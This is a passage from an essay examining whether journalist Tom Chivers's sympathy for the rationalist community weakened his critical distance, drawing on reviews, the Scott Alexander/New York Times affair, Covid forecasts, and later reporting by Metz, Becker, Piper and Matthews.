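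Will Wilkinson, a writer with many friends in the community, gave the fullest defence of Metz, and Newcomer recommended it. Wilkinson asks readers to imagine the affair from Metz's side. Metz proposes an ordinary article, its subject deletes his own popular blog overnight, and strangers then abuse Metz online. Wilkinson argues that any competent reporter would wonder what the man was hiding and look for posts that a patient might find offensive. He says this is speculation, but it explains why an article that began with Covid ended up with Murray, without assuming that anyone acted with malice.

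### What did Chivers get wrong?

In March 2021, someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked what mistakes the movement was making with journalists. Chivers was reluctant to advise anyone "after I got it so badly wrong with the Scott Alexander/NYT stuff". He didn't say which part he had got wrong.

Chivers may have been right about Metz in June 2020. When Alexander started blogging again, before the article came out, he wrote that he didn't think the Times had planned a hatchet job. Most of Metz's first interviewees and questions were sympathetic, and the paper went to people who hated Alexander only after he deleted his blog. Chivers had judged the reporter's attitude at the time, but rationalists took this as a prediction about an article that came out eight months later. He had no say over the Times' rule on names or over what its editors would want after a public fight.

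Chivers's advice to talk to Metz probably did little harm to Alexander. Metz had found the surname on his own and could have written the article without the rationalists' help. The advice even partly worked, since Friedman's praise appeared near the top of the article. But friendly sources couldn't control the rest of it. Aaronson listed 14 complaints about the article and said he had told Metz the missing side of every one.

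Chivers still advised the forum to find journalists they trusted. He admitted that this was "kind of unhelpful", and he had tried to do the same with Metz. One of Aaronson's readers suggested a stricter rule, which was to give long interviews only to reporters within two degrees of deep trust. By that rule, Chivers was a safe choice for the rationalists in his book, because Paul Crowley knew both him and them. Chivers had spoken to Metz and liked what he heard, but he never claimed to know him that well.

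Another reader told Aaronson that a tenured professor can withstand a bad article, while the people he was urging to talk could lose their jobs. Chivers, too, risked only some embarrassment. A third reader asked Aaronson what he had learned, and he answered that a call from a reporter isn't as normal for "civilians" as it is for academics. At first he said he would even talk to Metz again, but within days, in *On standing up sans backbone*, he had changed his mind. He thought working with Metz, even on an article about quantum computing, would reward Metz for how he had treated Alexander.

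## Did sympathy cost him critical distance?

Two of the longest reviews of *The AI Does Not Hate You* came from people who knew many of its subjects. One of the reviewers, Scott Aaronson, also appears in the book. In 2014 he wrote a comment on his own blog about how terrified he had been, as a teenager and young man, that any woman he desired would think him a creep. Some feminist bloggers attacked him for it, and Alexander wrote a furious 10,000-word defence. Chivers tells the story in the book and calls the comment "thoughtful and rather sweet". Aaronson calls the book "a triumph" in his review and quotes the passage about himself, so readers can see why he might feel grateful.

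### What the reviewers said

Chivers counts Aaronson as a member of the community. Aaronson says he kept out of it for years, partly because it struck him as a bit of a cult, and moved closer after the row over his comment showed him who his friends were.

Aaronson expected critics to say that Chivers understood the rationalists so well, and agreed with them so often, that he must be "a closet rationalist" who couldn't write about them with detachment. Aaronson replied that the book is what you get if you treat rationalists as very clever people you might learn from and not as "monkeys in a zoo". He also said that Chivers constantly challenges the people he meets, often with objections that, if correct, would refute their worldview, and that the rationalists love it.

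That second reply is less reassuring than it sounds, because people who enjoy arguing about whether AI will kill everyone don't mind when a visitor argues with them about it. A better test of a reporter's independence is whether he asks about things his hosts would rather not discuss, such as who pays the rent or what happened after somebody complained.

Peter McCluskey, the insider who liked the book's explanation of AI risk, objected to other parts of it. Chivers calls the rationalists thoroughgoing utilitarians, but McCluskey says the leading ones judge actions by their consequences and mostly avoid committing to so specific a theory. He also says Chivers gives only "vague hints" about why other AIs couldn't stop a bad one. Chivers spends seven chapters on biases, ends with the warning that knowing about them can make you more biased, and goes no further. Later he uses an exercise from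 the Center for Applied Rationality to work through his own mixed feelings about AI, apparently without noticing that many rationalists see such exercises as part of the answer to bias.

All of these are complaints that Chivers hadn't got far enough into rationalism. McCluskey ends by wishing that Chivers and Yudkowsky would write a book together, and calls Chivers's book "a close substitute". He means this as praise, but it is at least as awkward for Chivers as anything hostile reviewers said.

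Poole (2019), reviewing the book for the Spectator in *Could AI enslave humanity before it destroys it entirely?*, found it "pleasantly journalistic if rather dishevelled" and preferred a new one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He wondered whether the rationalists were a doomsday movement, or even a "sex cult", as one sceptic had put it, but decided that we might have to take them seriously anyway, as we would an asteroid. When an AI researcher told Chivers that the idea of an intelligent thing destroying the world was silly, Chivers printed the remark. Poole responded to it by pointing to what the one intelligent species we know of is doing to the world. Even a reviewer who joked about "cultists" found the worry more persuasive than the sceptic's reply, so readers evidently didn't have to be fond of the rationalists to take that view from the book.

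Balakrishnan's *Saving the world from AI?*, in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, called the book an "eye-opening tour" of how the rationalists form opinions, and said it had alerted him to many well-funded institutions in the field. The Times Literary Supplement thought Chivers was following a formula that Wired's chroniclers of Silicon Valley had pioneered in the 1990s, though it also found the book informative. The Times Literary Supplement's comments come from praise Hachette UK selected to sell the book, so the full review may have been cooler.

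No journalist seems to have published a sustained criticism of how Chivers covers the rationalists. The closest thing is the blog post *Scott Alexander Siskind & Slate Star Codex* (2024), which calls Alexander's intellectual seriousness a "thin façade" over far-right ideas. If that is right, Chivers has chosen a bad model for his own writing. But the lack of direct criticism is weak evidence that his coverage is sound, because Chivers suspected that the hardback had sold poorly, and books with few readers attract little criticism. It is more useful to look at places where his sympathy could have misled him.

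### Eleven pages on feminism and neoreaction

The book has a six-page chapter on the charge that rationalists are hostile to women and a five-page chapter on their links with the neoreactionaries. A LessWrong reader with some responsibility for the site's name thought both chapters were sensible and said the defence in them was more or less the one Alexander would have given.

According to that reader, the feminism chapter is mostly about Aaronson's comment, Alexander's reply to its critics, Alexander's theory of why so few programmers are women, and the outcry over James Damore, an engineer whom Google fired in 2017 for a memo on the same subject. All four concern things men wrote, three of them by Alexander or his friend Aaronson. Chivers does quote the other side, including a blogger who heard "a yalp of entitlement" in Aaronson's comment. But he has already called the comment sweet and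 said that the bloggers picked it up "weirdly", so readers get his judgment of the comment and its critics before they reach the quotation.

In Chivers's account, Alexander argues that privilege has more than one dimension, and that society can make both women in science and shy male nerds miserable, in different ways. That seems right to me, but it can't show how the community treats the women in it.

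A commenter on Aaronson's review quoted a female colleague who said that seeing her male friends join one by one had been "like watching the stars go out". Aaronson wondered whether she had ever tried a meetup. The chapter gives little space to people like her, judging by the LessWrong reader's description.

The neoreaction chapter covers Curtis Yarvin, the movement's best-known writer, who posted on an early rationalist blog as Mencius Moldbug. Chivers argues that comment sections are terrible everywhere, and that people whom nobody else will debate seek out a group that debates anyone politely. This explains well how the far right arrived, but it leaves open how many rationalists they persuaded and what leading rationalists thought in private.

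Chivers could hardly have found the private 2014 email attributed to Alexander, which became public two years after the book came out. But he had little reason to look further once he had accepted Alexander's public explanation. On these two subjects, Chivers' sympathy does seem to have weakened his critical distance.

### Who was early on Covid?

In April 2020 Chivers wrote an essay for UnHerd about who had seen the pandemic coming. He thought precise forecasts were too much to ask. In mid-March, 18 experts surveyed by the University of Massachusetts had guessed, on average, that the US would have 20,000 confirmed cases by 29 March; the actual number was 122,653. But he did blame governments and the media for ignoring a small chance of something terrible.

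Chivers included himself in the criticism. His first article on the virus, in January, had the headline "China's coronavirus will not be the next Black Death". This was true, but he now saw that "I didn't actually say anything which could make me right or wrong". He thought he was more to blame than other journalists, because he had written a book about this kind of reasoning. This time he ended with three forecasts, each at 65% confidence. One was that Britain would have fewer than 50,000 confirmed Covid deaths by April 2021, but it had more than twice that. Another was that schools would reopen to most children before the late-May half term. In England they began reopening on 1 June, just after it.

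Chivers counted the Bay Area rationalists from his book among the people who had got it right. Blogs such as Put A Num On It and Slate Star Codex had said "weeks before the rest of us" that stockpiling was fine and that masks might be a good idea. He conceded that he might be choosing them in hindsight because they turned out to be right, but he had followed the arguments as they happened and didn't think hindsight was the full explanation.

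A sceptical effective altruist later went through the dates on LessWrong and found them less flattering. The forum's first post on the virus was cautious and recommended vitamins. Its members began to sound really worried only in the second half of February. By then the New York Times had reported, on 2 February, that many leading experts expected a pandemic. On 25 February the US Centers for Disease Control warned Americans that disruption to daily life might be severe, and San Francisco declared an emergency. LessWrong's most prominent call to prepare appeared on 28 February, a day after its author published it on his own blog, Put A Num On It.

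Chivers was writing for British readers, though, and Britain was slower. The government told people to avoid non-essential contact on 16 March and announced a lockdown a week later, so anyone in London who followed the blog's advice had a head start of more than two weeks. Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, has credited the rationalists with convincing him that policy had to change, although by 14 March more than 200 scientists were publicly demanding that too. Chivers had also cited people outside LessWrong, such as the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who was criticising the media's complacency in early February. A fair version of his claim would be that some rationalists were ahead of the British government and much of the press, but not of America's public health officials.

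Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher and committed effective altruist, was much less kind to the movement from inside it. On a podcast that same April, he said that many of its members had been ahead of most people, but that a "miasma of obnoxious stupidity" surrounded much of their discussion. He said some were working out for themselves things they could have looked up in an epidemiology textbook. Chivers was harder on himself than on the blogs he admired. He went back and examined his own January article, but gave no dates for the blogs.

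### Metz goes to Lighthaven

By August 2025 the community had a headquarters, which Metz's *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025) describes. Lighthaven is an old hotel complex that covers much of a city block in Berkeley. Metz found from property records that a company owned by the organisation behind LessWrong had paid $16.5 million for it about three years earlier. According to a legal complaint, the money came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was convicted of fraud in 2023. The buyers later returned Bankman-Fried's share in a settlement.

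Metz also reported that rationalists and effective altruists had put hundreds of millions of dollars into companies, laboratories and think tanks, and that a summer programme at Lighthaven had become a route to jobs at AI companies. These details help readers judge how a small group's opinions spread so widely, though they don't show whether AI is dangerous. A reporter who asks only whether the opinions are true could easily miss them. Chivers couldn't have reported most of this in 2019, because it hadn't happened yet.

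Metz framed all this as a story about religion. He called Lighthaven a temple, compared its weekly reading group on the Sequences to Bible study, quoted a theology professor and a Harvard chaplain, and wrote of the rationalists' "near-religious concerns about A.I." Zack M. Davis, who had questioned him about the 2021 article, asked him on the record why he had used "near-religious". In Davis's *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven* (2025), Metz replied that people in the community used stronger language themselves. He said ordinary readers needed to understand that nobody knew how to get from existing AI to a machine that could destroy humanity. In an audio commentary, he had called the case for powerful AI arriving soon "an argument based on faith".

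Davis objected that an uncertain argument is different from a leap of faith. He cited a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that the length of tasks the models could complete was doubling every seven months. Metz answered that METR had also found that AI tools slowed programmers down, and that trends sometimes stop. Davis told him that this would have been a great thing to put in the article. That criticism seems fair, because Metz had a factual objection that readers could have checked and gave them a religious comparison instead.

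Chivers has continued to write about AI and religion. In May 2026 he wrote about how people at the centre of the AI industry had dismissed Pope Leo's warnings. The blog post *Building a machine God* (2026) quotes his interview with Jeremy Nixon, a co-founder of a San Francisco "hacker house", who said he had met a generation of scientists who shunned traditional religion in favour of technology. The philosopher Émile Torres goes further in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), treating those who fear AI and those who want to speed it up as rival believers in one faith. The comparison explains loyalty and ritual well, but it doesn't help settle whether to build superintelligence, because it applies equally to people who want to build it and people who want to ban it.

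### Becker on power

The writer Adam Becker is more interested in who benefits. The publisher's summary of his book *More Everything Forever* (2025) says that Silicon Valley's obsessions with immortality and AI tyrants are "about oligarchic power, not preparing for the future". In the Tech Policy Press interview *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, the host says that about 130 pages in, the book turns to eugenics, racism and sexism among rationalists and effective altruists. Chivers had been brief and forgiving on these subjects.

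The political scientist Henry Farrell gives a reason to pay this attention to power. In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a favourable review of Becker, Farrell (2025) says, based on off-the-record conversations, that prominent people in the Biden administration expected AI to start improving itself before long. He thinks this was the main reason America cut off China's access to the most advanced chips. If he is right, an idea that rationalists had spent years discussing online helped to shape American foreign policy. It would then matter more whether the idea is correct, which is Chivers' question, and also how it reached the White House.

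Becker, like Philip Ball, is weakest when he moves from people's motives for a belief to whether it is true. In Singularity Weblog's *Adam Becker on More Everything Forever and Big Tech's Future Myths*, he calls AI overlords "distractions from the present", but they are distractions only if the danger is imaginary. One reader who shared much of Becker's dislike of those billionaires complained that he had attacked weak versions of the argument for worrying about AI. Becker's account of motives also fits some people better than others. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has an obvious interest in grand predictions about AI, whereas Yudkowsky wants to shut down AI development.

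Dislike can bias a writer's judgement as much as affection can. Dave Karpf interviewed Becker about Yudkowsky's latest book for *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, and introduces the book as deserving Becker's "scathing" review. He then admits that he likes to post his reactions to books he hates as he reads them, because "everyone needs hobbies". His disclosure is honest, and it should make readers about as careful as Chivers' "huge fan" remark does.

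### Critics who like Yudkowsky

Kelsey Piper reviewed the same book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares. In her review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (The Argument, 2025), she says that when a book claims we are all going to die, the only question that matters is whether it is correct. She adds in a footnote, "I know Eliezer Yudkowsky; I like him."

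Her review is still severe. She accepts that a superintelligent machine with its own goals could kill everyone, and likens human plans for containing such a machine to five-year-olds plotting a raid on the biscuits. But she finds little argument for two of the book's steps. One is that nobody can build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly without also giving it long-term goals. The other is that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. She calls the book the most frustrating she has read in several years. She could find these gaps because she had been arguing with Yudkowsky about them for years, an advantage a more distant reviewer wouldn't have had.

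Clara Collier, in Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, likewise discloses that she worries about superintelligence before criticising the book. Neither review covers the community's finances or its casualties, and Piper says she is leaving the author and the politics aside. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* (2025) does mention them, saying that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction inspired both Caroline Ellison, who ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm, and Ziz, the leader of the Zizians. That is relevant to Yudkowsky's influence, though he isn't to blame for everything his readers do.

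### Matthews changes his mind

Dylan Matthews was too sceptical of concerns about AI, the opposite of the mistake people might suspect Chivers of making. In 2015 he went to an effective altruism conference as a reporter for Vox, expecting to hear about bed nets, and found everyone discussing AI. He wrote that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting the movement from the world's poorest people. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he says it is now "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong".

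Matthews explains that he had assumed mainstream computer scientists and insurers would already be preparing for AI if it mattered so much, and that he distrusted anything that sounded like futurism. The people he met and didn't take seriously enough included Chris Olah, who went on to co-found Anthropic, and Buck Shlegeris, whom Chivers later interviewed for his book. Matthews now trusts this community far more, partly because two of its forecasters predicted AI's progress in 2025 very accurately, though they underestimated AI companies' revenue.

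Matthews's article is good evidence that a reporter can miss an enormous story because the people telling it seem odd. It is weaker evidence that AI will be a catastrophe, since people can be right that a technology will matter and wrong about how it will turn out. Matthews also discloses that he now works for the funder once called Open Philanthropy, which he used to cover as a journalist and which has backed much of this work. That puts him closer to his subject than Chivers ever was. Trusting a group's forecasts also gives him no basis for judging how its members treat each other.

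In 2025, the best source on what had gone wrong in the community was Ozy Brennan, who had belonged to it for years. Metz quoted Brennan, who had presented a winter solstice celebration, warning the audience that all the children would die if humanity failed. He covered claims of sexual harassment and complaints about race science in a single sentence. That same month, Brennan published the Asterisk essay on the community's cults. Leslie (2025), who calls rationalism "an admirable project in many ways", reported the essay's findings in *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley*. About half a dozen groups had gone badly wrong, and two of them believed that they were communicating with demons.
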